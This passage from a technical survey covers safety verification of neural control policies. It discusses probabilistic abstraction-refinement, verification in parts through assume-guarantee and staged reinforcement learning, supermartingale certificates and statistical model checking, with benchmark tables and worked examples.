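None of these results account for probabilities. A policy counts as unsafe if any possible run fails, however unlikely the failure. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) combines the method with probabilistic CEGAR. The tool collects abstract paths as before. It first checks whether the environment allows enough of them from a single starting state, and runs the more computationally demanding checks on the network only if it does.

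The limit on the failure probability can also vary during the search. The tool raises or lowers it in steps of 0.05 and keeps the conditions it has found, until the lower and upper bounds on the worst-case failure probability are at most 0.05 apart. The benchmarks are versions of the earlier ones in which chance affects safety, for example because blocks sometimes drop onto the table. These results are for policies that ignore costs and may choose unavailable actions:

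| Task | Units per layer | Bounds on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| 8-puzzle | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | stopped at the time or memory limit |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | stopped at the time or memory limit |

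The tool finished 16 of 32 instances within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In ten of those, the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95, so the tool could finish by finding enough real failures, and the upper bound could stay at 1. In the other six, the tool also had to prove an upper bound below 1, and five of those six had four blocks. The lowest upper bound was 0.19. These policies fail often, so the experiments don't test whether the method could prove an upper bound such as 0.01.

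Long lists of paths are a major obstacle. In eight instances the tool collected more than 10,000 paths for one counterexample, and six of those runs didn't finish. Vinzent and colleagues suggest representing sets of paths more compactly, which would serve the same purpose as Chadha and Viswanathan's small MDPs.

They also wrote the networks into the input languages of five probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Only Storm finished any instance. It finished one in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 for the new tool. Storm's own refinement method, a variant of the game-based approach, finished none. This comparison puts the general tools at a disadvantage, because they have to work through the network's arithmetic inside the model, whereas COOL-MC queries the network from outside. But in the 2022 experiments, a program that queried the network from outside ran out of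 its 4 GB of memory on every task except a small racing game.

### Choosing a policy that is easier to verify

If the neural network makes each query slow, we can replace it with a simpler model. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli et al., 2024) keeps the counterexample-guided loop but uses policies that add up the outputs of many decision trees, along with a solver built for such trees. The trees were trained to imitate neural policies. They performed about as well and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

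Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, use networks whose hidden units are logical formulas, such as "$x = 3$ and $y \le 5$". Their 26 benchmarks have between about $10^4$ and $10^{45}$ states. Within 24 hours, the method settled only five of the original neural policies, compared with 12 of the formula networks trained to copy the neural policy's choices and 16 of those trained to copy its scores for all actions. In one case the time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. But most of the policies it settled were unsafe, and some of the networks trained on scores reached the goal far less often than the originals. Simulation found a failure in 18 of the 21 neural policies that the method couldn't settle, so it makes sense to run a simulation before attempting a proof.

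*Trainify*, which Jin, Tian and colleagues published in 2022, brings verification into training. It divides a continuous state space into boxes and gives the network the boundaries of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore acts the same way throughout each box, so one query per box is enough to determine its action there. If the policy fails a check, Trainify uses the counterexample to split boxes and trains again on the finer division. On six standard control tasks, Jin and colleagues found no loss of reward compared with conventional training.

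That result may not hold for harder tasks. If a box contains pendulum positions on both sides of upright, any single push will be wrong for some of them. Trainify would split the box if this led to a safety violation, but not if the pendulum just balanced less well. Each round of training also produces a new policy, so Trainify has to repeat its earlier checks. Like the original policy predicate abstraction, Trainify proves what can or can't happen without computing probabilities. It also can't verify an already trained network.

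### Shrinking the network

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020), Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz use the same loop to simplify the network instead of the state space. To prove that an output never exceeds some limit, they merge units in a way that can only increase the output.

Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2),$$

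whose output is at most 6. To merge the two units, we keep the larger weight for each input and add the weights leading out, which gives

$$\hat y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2).$$

Because the inputs aren't negative, $\hat y$ is never smaller than $y$. The maximum of $\hat y$ is 8, so checking the merged network is enough to prove a limit of 9. For a limit of 7, the check gives the counterexample $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Evaluating the original network once on this input gives 6, so the counterexample is spurious, and the loop separates the units again.

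Elboher and colleagues reported that this made Marabou considerably faster on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. A 2022 follow-up saved information from the solver's search on the merged network and reused it after each split. *DeepAbstract* (2020) instead merges units that behave similarly on sampled inputs. This can shrink a network a lot, but similar behaviour on a sample does not guarantee similar behaviour on other inputs. Transferring a result to the original network therefore requires a bound on the error.

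Merging units has not become the standard approach. The leading tools in the 2026 competition described in the first section combine fast bounds with repeated splitting. When verifying whole runs, a smaller network would make each solver query faster but would not reduce the number of queries.

### When refinement stops early

The 2022 experiments contain an example of each outcome. In Blocksworld, the proof succeeded as soon as the abstraction included every condition except those about costs. The cost variables multiply the number of states but don't determine how many blocks are on the table. In the racing game, the method proved nothing until it had added every possible condition. By then the abstraction was identical to the original system, whose states took less than a second to list directly.

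Refinement therefore works best if safety depends on only some of the variables. But if the network's choices near unsafe states depend on the cost variables, the abstraction has to track those variables too.

The form of the conditions also matters. Suppose $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 99, and the network brakes exactly when $x > y$. The single condition $x > y$ captures this exactly with two abstract states. But witness splitting only produces conditions on one variable at a time, such as $x < 40$. If the proof depends on the exact boundary, it needs all 99 thresholds for $x$ and all 99 for $y$, because each is the only one that separates some pair of neighbouring states across the boundary. The abstraction then has 10,000 states, as many as the full model, and the loop has also had to build and check every intermediate abstraction.

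A looser safety limit can make verification faster. For one four-block policy with a failure probability between 0.27 and 0.28, proving a limit of 0.3 took 805 seconds, while proving a limit of 0.5 took 399. For another, the limit made almost no difference to the time.

Refinement is also slow when the failure probability is spread over many unlikely events. Spieker and colleagues use a similar loop to recover text that their tool has discarded. The loop ranks each discarded branch by the probability of reaching it times the probability lost there, restores the highest-ranked branches and checks the model again. This works well if a few branches account for most of the missing probability, but if it is spread thinly over thousands, the loop has to restore nearly all of them.

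*Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) uses selective refinement to find good policies rather than to check a given one. Its method repeatedly refines the parts of an MDP where the current solution is most fragile. On models of up to a million states, the method was up to twice as fast as PRISM. However, COOL-MC has built larger chains without any refinement.

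## Can a policy be verified in parts?

Merging and refinement both work on a model of the whole system. The third remedy is to divide the system, verify each part on its own and combine the results. How much this saves depends on whether the parts run at the same time or one after another.

Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor has 1,000 states, and its controller, together with the floor it drives on, has 100,000. The sensor and controller run at the same time, so the full model may need a state for every combination, or 100 million. Checking them separately avoids multiplying their state counts. Now suppose the robot crosses 20 rooms in turn, each with 100,000 states. The robot is in one room at a time, so the counts add up to 2 million. Checking the rooms separately still covers all 2 million states, but the computer only has to hold one room in memory at a time, and a result for one room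 may apply to others like it.

### A sensor and a controller

We can't verify the controller entirely on its own, because its actions depend on the sensor's readings. Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces the sensor with an assumption about it. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu published an assume-guarantee rule for probabilistic systems in 2010.

Let $A$ mean that the sensor misses no obstacle during a trip, and $G$ that the robot doesn't crash. The rule requires two checks:

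1. The sensor alone satisfies $A$ with probability at least 0.99, whatever the controller does.
2. The controller satisfies $G$ with probability at least 0.97 for any source of readings that satisfies $A$ with probability at least 0.99.

If both hold, the complete robot satisfies $G$ with probability at least 0.97. Writing $S \parallel C$ for the sensor and controller running together, the rule is

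$$\frac{S \models P_{\ge 0.99}[A] \qquad\quad C \models P_{\ge 0.99}[A] \rightarrow P_{\ge 0.97}[G]}{S \parallel C \models P_{\ge 0.97}[G]}.$$

The check on the controller only has to record whether the sensor has missed an obstacle yet, which at most doubles the 100,000 states, so nobody has to build the model with 100 million states.

The figure would be 0.97 if the robot crashes with probability at most 0.02 on trips without a miss, and a miss always causes a crash. The 0.01 risk of a miss and the 0.02 risk of other crashes add up to 0.03. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.98 would give a slightly better figure, 0.9702, but that assumes misses are independent of other crashes. The rule allows for the possibility that misses occur only on trips that would otherwise have gone well.

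The rule is sound because the controller's part in any run of the complete robot is a run that the controller could have had with some source of readings. The controller's check covers every source that satisfies the assumption, and the sensor's check shows that the real sensor is one of them. The controller's check uses a solver to search for a source of readings that keeps the probability of $A$ at 0.99 or more while pushing the probability of $G$ below 0.97. This search is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time.

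A longer chain of parts works the same way. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) give the example of a sender, a radio channel and a receiver. The sender faces a collision with probability below 0.1. If that bound holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if the channel's bound holds, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The 0.7 bound already applies to the whole system, so the probabilities don't need to be multiplied.

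The sensor may miss more obstacles when the robot drives fast, in which case it won't satisfy $A$ for every possible controller. A circular version of the rule handles this by adding a check on the controller's speed. We first show that, for any sensor readings, the controller drives slowly enough with some probability. We then show that the sensor satisfies $A$ when the controller drives this slowly, and that the controller avoids crashes when $A$ holds.

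### Where the assumption comes from

An engineer often knows what a sensor should do and can write the assumption by hand. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automated the search for assumptions in 2010 with L\*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from queries about which sequences of events it should accept. L\* proposes an automaton as the assumption, and the tool computes the highest probability with which the sensor satisfies it. If that probability is too low for the controller's check to succeed, the tool gets a counterexample, which either shows that the real system violates the requirement or is used to refine the automaton.

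The search can fail because some true requirements have no proof of this form. Mertens and colleagues point out that a different style of reasoning is complete. Its assumption is a probabilistic model that can imitate everything the sensor does, and a suitable model exists for every true requirement. But the only suitable model may be the sensor itself, in which case verification becomes no easier.

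If the controller is a neural network, COOL-MC could build the controller's side of the model, but it would have to query the network on every reading that the assumption allows, including readings the real sensor never gives.

We can also apply the rule with the network as the component that must satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in 2023 for an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a runway. They computed which sequences of network outputs would keep the aircraft safe, without analysing the network, and used these sequences as the assumption. The network still has to satisfy it, so they suggest a monitor that checks the outputs during operation.

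### When the parts have uncertain probabilities

Fog may make the sensor miss more obstacles and also make the floor slippery. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends the rules to models whose probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters, such as the fog's density. If both checks succeed for every density in a range, the conclusion holds throughout that range.

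Splitting the system is especially valuable here because parameters make even a single model hard to check. Computing a failure probability takes polynomial time without parameters, but with them, even deciding whether any parameter values satisfy a requirement is NP-hard. Mertens and colleagues also prove a monotonicity rule. If more fog never improves the outcome for any part, in a sense the rule defines precisely, then it never improves the outcome for the whole system. We then only have to check the densest fog.

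The 2026 paper covers probabilities known only to lie in intervals. When models with such probabilities are combined in the usual way, a guarantee about one part doesn't carry over to the combined model. Suppose two sensors each independently miss an obstacle with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The usual method multiplies the ends of the intervals, which gives each of the four joint outcomes a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. These intervals allow both sensors to miss with probability 0.36, only the first to miss with probability 0.32, and the other two outcomes to have probability 0.16 each. The first sensor would then miss with probability 0.68, even though a proof about that sensor alone correctly gives a limit of 0.6.

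Mertens and colleagues show that the rules also can't be carried over directly when an unknown probability has to keep the same value in each state throughout a run. But they prove sound rules for intervals if the combined model keeps the sensors independent and the unknown probabilities may change during a run. Both papers are theoretical, so we don't yet know how much these rules would save on a robot with a neural controller.

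### One room after another

When a policy's parts run one after another, the natural way to divide it is into subtasks such as "cross this room". *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives each subtask its own policy, a set of entry states $I$, a set of exit states $F$ and a time limit. Verifying a subtask means showing that, from every state in $I$, its policy reaches $F$ within the time limit with probability at least $p$.

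Suppose two stages have guarantees $p_1$ and $p_2$, and every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. Then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = \sum_{s \in F_1} P(\text{stage 1 exits at } s)\,P(\text{stage 2 succeeds from } s) \ge p_1\,p_2.$$

The stages don't have to be independent, because the second guarantee holds from every possible exit state, however the robot reached it.

The bound fails if some exit states lie outside the next policy's entry set. For example, the policy for one room may succeed by driving through the door at up to 2 m/s, while the next policy's guarantee covers only speeds up to 0.5 m/s. Each policy could meet its own requirement with probability 0.99, and the robot could still crash just after the door on every trip. Neary and colleagues therefore specify exits by speed as well as position in a version of their labyrinth where the robot is a rolling ball.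 The ball must be within 0.5 m of a given point and moving at no more than 0.5 m/s.

Average success over the entry states isn't enough either. Suppose a policy always fails from the leftmost 1 per cent of a doorway and always succeeds from the rest. Its average success over the doorway is 0.99, but if the previous policy always brings the agent in through that leftmost 1 per cent, the actual success rate is 0.

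A badly drawn region can also contain states from which no policy can succeed. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) give the example of a region between two stages that includes a trap. Their tool AutoSpec uses sampled runs to find such problems. It can shrink the region, add a waypoint or look for another route. Any run that meets the revised specification also meets the original. But shrinking an entry region gives the previous stage a smaller target, so AutoSpec has to retrain that stage. It also estimates its success probabilities from samples.

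### The arithmetic of twenty stages

Small failure probabilities build up over a long chain. Twenty stages that each succeed with probability 0.99 guarantee only

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

For an overall guarantee of 0.99 across 20 stages, each stage needs a guarantee of $0.99^{1/20}$, or about 0.9995. Each stage's allowed failure probability is therefore about 20 times smaller than that of the whole trip.

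If the stage guarantees come from proofs, this only makes the proofs harder. If they come from simulation, the extra simulation is easy to calculate. About 300 complete trips without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that trips from the tested start succeed with probability at least 0.99. To show at least 0.9995 for all 20 stages at once with the same confidence, we need about 12,000 runs of each stage without a failure. Each run covers a twentieth of a trip, so this takes as much simulation as 12,000 complete trips, which is 40 times as much. Splitting a task makes little sense if the only aim is to test one fixed route. It is useful when the whole task is too hard to verify by proof, or when the same stages will be used on many routes.

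### Training stages to meet a requirement

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) tested the framework on a labyrinth with 1,600 states and 12 possible stages, with a required success probability of 0.95. Every action had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a different one. Each stage had a network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

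A small high-level model treats each stage as a single action that either succeeds or ends the task. The method uses this model to calculate the success probability each stage needs, and trains only the stages it needs. It first chose the shortest route, which had four stages and passed through rooms with lava. One of these rooms needed a success probability of about 0.97, but its policy reached only 0.88 before the training budget ran out. Since 0.88 is below the 0.95 required for the whole route, improving the other three stages could not have been enough. The method then switched to a longer route with five stages and required 0.99 from each, which gives an overall success probability of $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$.

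The whole process took under two million training steps, while a single network trained on the complete task took about 30 million. In the rolling-ball version, training in stages took 450,000 steps, and the single network had still not met the requirement after 13 million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they gave the staged method the entry and exit regions in advance.

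The theorem that combines the stages is exact, but its inputs were estimates. For each stage, Neary and colleagues ran the policy 300 times from random entry states, which measures an average instead of the worst case. Even for the average, 300 runs are too few. If all five policies had succeeded in every run, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the overall probability of success is at least 0.926.

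In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) prove the guarantee for each stage instead. They train each policy together with a certificate, which is a function over states. If the function is shown to have certain properties, the policy's failure probability is bounded. The bound holds from every entry state and has no time limit. Their robot moves through a square of nine rooms, and random noise disturbs each step.

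With four hours allowed for each stage, the proven success probabilities ranged from 0.577 to 0.751. The best complete route had three stages, with

$$0.723 \times 0.615 \times 0.745 \approx 0.33.$$

An overall guarantee of 0.99 would require about 0.997 for each of these stages. The policies are probably much better than their guarantees, since none of the plotted runs hit a wall, and Žikelić and colleagues note that their method's bounds aren't necessarily tight. When they applied the same method to the whole task, it proved nothing. That failure was partly due to the policy, since a single policy trained for the whole task did sometimes hit a wall.

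### Reusing rooms

A building with many similar rooms may need only a few policies. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), is an earlier version of *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. In its experiments, an agent crosses a grid of nine rooms, each with 20×20 cells, while adversaries move within and between them. The researchers trained four policies, one for each exit direction, instead of four for every room, or 36 in total. Each policy uses a latent model like those described earlier, and a planner chooses the exit for each room.

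The planner has to remember which door the agent came in by, because the agent may be able to reach the east exit safely from the north door but not from the west door. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the planner never needs to remember more than the entry door.

They trained the policies for a 3×3 grid of rooms and then used them on larger ones. The "scores" in this table are discounted with $\gamma = 0.99$, so they fall as trips get longer:

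| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Measured success | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.075 |
| 3×3 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 5×5 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 5×5 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| 7×7 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

Dividing the task clearly helped, since a single network trained on the 3×3 grid failed to learn to reach the goal, even with three lives and a longer time limit. The predictions are less convincing because they overestimate success, which is the more dangerous error in a safety claim. Delgrange and colleagues describe them as close to the observed values, but the predicted score was about twice the measured one in the best case and hundreds of times too high in the worst.

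One likely reason is that the adversaries started in arbitrary places during training, but in the full grid their positions depend on what happened in earlier rooms. The paper proves a bound that allows for this shift in starting conditions, but the bound can include a very large factor. If training and use differ in how often the agent starts from each entry state, the factor is the largest ratio between the two frequencies, raised to the power of the number of states. For a ratio of 1.01 and 1,000 states, the factor is about 21,000.

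### Rooms with several exits and loops

A model that counts each stage as either a success or a failure can be too pessimistic. Suppose the robot crosses room 1 safely with probability 0.99. In room 2, it reaches the goal with probability 0.79, returns to the start of room 1 with probability 0.20, and crashes with probability 0.01. If we count a return as a failure, the overall guarantee is $0.99 \times 0.79 \approx 0.78$. But a robot that returns can try again, so the true probability of success is

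$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.79}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.20} \approx 0.975.$$

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) keeps the information needed for this calculation. A string diagram is a drawing of boxes joined by wires, with precise rules for what each way of joining them means. Here each box is an MDP with several entrances and exits. Boxes can be arranged in sequence or side by side as alternatives, and wires can lead back to earlier boxes.

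Once a policy is fixed, the result for a box is a small table. Let $A_{ij}$ be the probability of leaving by exit $j$ after coming in by entrance $i$. If every exit of this box leads to an entrance of another box with table $B$, the table for the pair is

$$(AB)_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,B_{jk},$$

which is ordinary matrix multiplication. A loop adds a sum over the number of times round, as in the two-room example. The method computes expected rewards as well, and for this it has to store both a reward and a probability for each entrance and exit. The rewards alone wouldn't be enough to combine two boxes correctly.

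This is very fast when parts of the model repeat. For 1,024 identical rooms in a row, we can analyse one room and square its table ten times. The tool, CompMDP, solved models with about 100 million states, more than 30 times the size of COOL-MC's largest chain, in 6 to 130 seconds. The user can also tell CompMDP to solve some groups of boxes as a single unit, because the smallest possible pieces aren't always best.

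These models had no neural policy, and the tool searched for the best possible policy instead of checking a given one. Searching is harder in one respect. The best way to cross a room may depend on what lies behind each exit, so the method has to keep results for many policies per room, whereas a fixed policy needs only one table per room. A room with 20 states and two actions in each has $2^{20}$, about a million, deterministic policies. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) addresses this by concentrating on policies for which no exit can become more likely without making another less likely.

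A fixed neural policy is harder in other respects. If one network controls the whole building and its input includes the robot's absolute position, it may act differently in two identical rooms, so each room needs its own analysis. Separate policies that see only the current room, like the four in the grid experiments, avoid this problem. The number of states in which the robot can enter a room must also be small. A doorway where the robot can arrive in 1,000 combinations of position and speed needs a table with up to a million entries, and with continuous positions and speeds the exact table would be infinite. Neary and colleagues avoid such tables by using entry and exit sets, but the resulting bound is looser.

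Watanabe and colleagues leave out parts that run at the same time. They expect such parts to need much more information at each interface than the probability of leaving by each exit.

### What if the policy was trained in one piece?

The main objection to verifying a large policy in parts is that it is usually one network trained end to end. Nothing inside the network corresponds to a subtask such as "cross the first room", and its layers have no specifications to check one by one.

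This is a serious problem for splitting the network itself, but less so for splitting a run. If the network has no memory, the current state determines everything it will do next, so we can choose regions at the doorways after training and check the same network from each region to the next. If the network has memory, the region at each doorway must also cover the memory's possible contents.

Regions chosen after training can be a poor fit because the network was never trained to stay within them. Suppose it usually drives through the middle of a doorway at 1 m/s, but sometimes cuts the corner at 2 m/s. A region that includes only the usual case misses some runs, and every missed run counts as a failure. A region that includes both cases also contains combinations the network almost never meets, such as moving at 2 m/s close to the door frame while turning the wrong way. The guarantee has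 to hold from these states as well, and it may be false there.

The usual reply is to train the system in parts from the start. In the labyrinth experiments, each policy began its training runs from random points across its whole entry region, so it practiced on states that a single network would rarely see. This is a good approach for new systems whose designers can identify suitable subtasks, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether an existing large network is safe.

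Training in parts also restricts what the system can do. Suppose the robot could cross 20 rooms, each 10 metres long, in 100 seconds at a steady 2 m/s. If it has to slow to 0.5 m/s at each of the 19 doors between them, braking and accelerating at 1 m/s², each door adds about 1.1 seconds and the trip takes 21 per cent longer. Wider limits at the doors would save time but make each stage harder to verify.

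The structure can also rule out good routes. The nine-room robot couldn't use the simplest route because the proof failed for one stage of it, and the labyrinth agent took a detour with an extra stage. Training a policy only to reach its own exit region also gives no reward for ending in the part of that region that would make the next stage easier.

It is hard to say how large these losses are in practice, because Neary and colleagues' comparisons with a single network measured training steps and success, not travel time. In all three sets of navigation experiments, the single network either failed or took far longer to train, so dividing the task improved performance. But these experiments used mazes with doors, where the subtasks are obvious and little information has to pass from one to the next. A car's journey through heavy traffic has no comparable dividing point. Wherever we divide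 it, the entry state has to include the positions and speeds of all nearby vehicles, and the policy for the next stretch has to work for nearly every combination of them.

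## Do methods that build no finite abstraction scale further?

Merging, refinement and verification in parts all end with a finite model that a computer has to store and solve. Other methods build no such model. They search for a function that proves a bound directly, follow sets of states forward in time, check the network one decision at a time, or count failures in simulation. Some handle more state variables than the interval abstractions described earlier, but those that handle the most prove less.

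### A function that doesn't rise on average

Suppose we give every state $s$ a number $V(s) \ge 0$ that meets three conditions:

1. $V(s) \le 1$ in every starting state.
2. $V(s) \ge \beta$ in every unsafe state.
3. From every other state, the average value after one step is no higher than the current value: $\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,V(s') \le V(s)$.

A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale, and the function $V$ is a certificate (a "barrier certificate" if the aim is only to avoid unsafe states). To get the failure bound, stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. After $k$ steps the average of $V$ is still at most 1. Unsafe runs contribute at least $\beta$ each to that average and the others at least 0, so

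$$\beta\,p_k(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}[V(s_k)] \le V(s_0) \le 1, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p_k(s_0) \le \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

This holds for every $k$, so it also bounds the probability of ever failing.

For the original warehouse robot, let $V$ be 1 at the start and in both aisles, 50 at a crash and 0 at the goal. The average after a step from an aisle is $0.02 \times 50 + 0.98 \times 0 = 1$, so the failure probability is at most $1/50 = 0.02$. The bound is exact because this $V$ is the true failure probability multiplied by 50. But a certificate only has to satisfy an inequality in every state, rather than the equation that the true failure probability satisfies, so a smooth function that is too high in most places can still prove a useful bound.

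This kind of certificate doesn't help with the patrolling robot, because the robot is certain to crash eventually. Over a finite horizon of $k$ steps, we can let $V$ rise by up to $c$ per step on average, and the same argument gives $p_k(s_0) \le (V(s_0) + ck)/\beta$. If $V$ is 0 on patrol and 1 after a crash, then $c = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$, so the bound for 100 steps is 0.1, close to the true value of 0.095.

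Much recent work proves a reach-avoid property, meaning that the system reaches its goal without first becoming unsafe. The proof requires $V$ to fall by at least some fixed amount per step on average until the run reaches the goal. Since $V$ can't go below 0, a run can't stay safe forever without reaching the goal.

### The check often needs a grid

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, presents certificates as a way to avoid the state explosion of finite abstractions. The difficulty then moves to finding the function. The usual approach is to train a second neural network to serve as $V$, in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

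1. The learner trains $V$ on sampled states and penalises violations of the conditions.
2. The verifier tries to prove the conditions for every state.
3. If it finds a state that violates them, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again.

Abate's version uses an SMT solver as the verifier, and these solvers slow down as the number of state variables grows. Many other tools divide the state space into cells instead. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) computes the average next value of $V$ from the centre of each cell. This average must be below the lowest value of $V$ in the cell by a margin of $\tau K$, where $\tau$ is the size of the cell and $K$ limits how fast the next value can change as the state moves. If the margin is too large, the verifier splits the cell.

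This grid takes much less computation and memory than a grid abstraction with the same number of cells, because the verifier checks each cell separately and stores no transitions. An interval MDP with 342,208 cells, the largest number in the experiments below, could need probabilities for 117 billion pairs of cells.

The number of cells depends heavily on $K$, and strict requirements make $K$ large. To prove a success probability of 0.999999, $V$ must rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their numerical examples, with a required probability of 0.9999, cells can be more than 60 times wider in each direction, so two state variables require at least 3,600 times fewer cells. The method proved success probabilities as high as 0.999999.

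Large networks cause a separate problem. $K$ depends on how steep the policy and certificate networks can be, and the standard bound on a network's steepness is the product of its layers' bounds. If each layer's bound is twice as high as it should be, the bound for a five-layer network is 32 times too high. Badings and colleagues also found a tighter calculation, which lowers the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4.

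Their learner adjusts the policy along with the certificate, so when the loop succeeds, the proof applies to the adjusted policy, and the original network may remain unverified.

### How many variables can a certificate handle?

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, built the check into the training. Their loss adds up the worst possible violation in every cell, so the proof is complete once the loss reaches zero. They tested it on a random process that can have any number of variables, with a required success probability of 0.95:

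| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

This is progress, since an earlier tool ran out of memory at three variables, but the running time still grows steeply. It increased by a factor of 6.6 from three to four variables and 27 from four to five. Even if adding a sixth variable multiplied the time by only 6.6, six variables would take about nine days.

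The process in the table is also easier than most control problems because its average motion is linear. When Kong and colleagues trained a neural controller together with its certificate, the largest systems had three variables. One of these, a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, required 23 hours and 167,411 cells.

For larger systems, they replaced the grid with random samples. They fixed all but the last layer of the certificate network and chose that layer's weights so that the conditions hold at every sample. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, and a ten-variable case with a million samples took 94 seconds. The result gives a success probability of 0.999994, but only if the conditions also hold at the unsampled states. The samples show, with near certainty, only that the conditions fail in at most 0.013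 per cent of the state space.

Kong and colleagues describe this exceptional region as very small, which is true of its volume. But in ten dimensions, a box that covers 41 per cent of each variable's range has a volume of only $0.41^{10}$, or about 0.013 per cent of the whole, and every run could still pass through it. The ten-variable result is therefore good evidence for a certificate, but it doesn't bound the failure probability.

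### Reusing a certificate after a change

If someone spills water in one room of the warehouse, the old proof no longer covers the robot. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to keep part of it without any retraining. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $V$ in the area where the robot's motion may have changed. By the argument above, the robot ever enters an area with values of at least $m$ with probability at most $1/m$. We can count every such entry as a failure, whatever the water does. If the old guarantee was a success probability of $\rho$, the new one is

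$$\min\left(\rho,\ 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

In their example, a robot moves between two rooms of a nine-room warehouse with a guarantee of 0.88. When something changes in a room off the robot's route, the guarantee falls to 0.70, which corresponds to an $m$ of about 3.3. Recovering a guarantee this way took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate.

The method works best for places the robot was already unlikely to visit. If the spill is on the robot's usual path, where $V$ may be below 1, none of the guarantee can be kept. In a system verified in parts, only the affected stages lose any of their guarantee, and a planner can route around them.

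### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, no run can fail within those steps. If a new region lies inside the previous one, the system can never leave the earlier region, so the proof covers all future steps. The method usually doesn't give probabilities.

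Verifiers that check single decisions are much more advanced. The best settled every question posed about an image classifier with 138 million parameters (see the first section). Marzari and colleagues consider this the most mature branch of the field, and only three entries in their table of methods cover more than one step. They also describe tools that map the inputs for which a network chooses a bad action. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. The tool PREMAP covered 91 per cent of the bad region in 13 seconds without including any good inputs, and a sampling tool did almost as well in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

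But even a perfect map of bad decisions doesn't show which runs are safe. If a car approaches a slower one so fast that it will crash even under full braking, every remaining decision to brake passes the check. The mistake came several steps earlier, and catching it requires identifying the states from which a crash can no longer be avoided. Finding those states requires reasoning about whole runs.

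The ARCH competition has a category for neural control systems, so Marzari and colleagues' claim that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks is slightly too strong. But the problems in that category are small, and results on them can't be compared directly with results from verifying single decisions.

### Counting failures in simulation

Statistical model checking runs the policy many times and calculates how far the observed failure rate could be from the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with confidence $1-\delta$ after

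$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 18,400 runs. If each takes a tenth of a second, the whole test takes half an hour. The formula contains neither the number of states nor the size of the network, which affect only the time per run.

However, reducing the error to one in a million would take 1.8 trillion runs by the same formula. If the policy completes about three million runs without failing, that is enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in a million runs. After even one failure, the same conclusion would need more runs. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the field's open problems.

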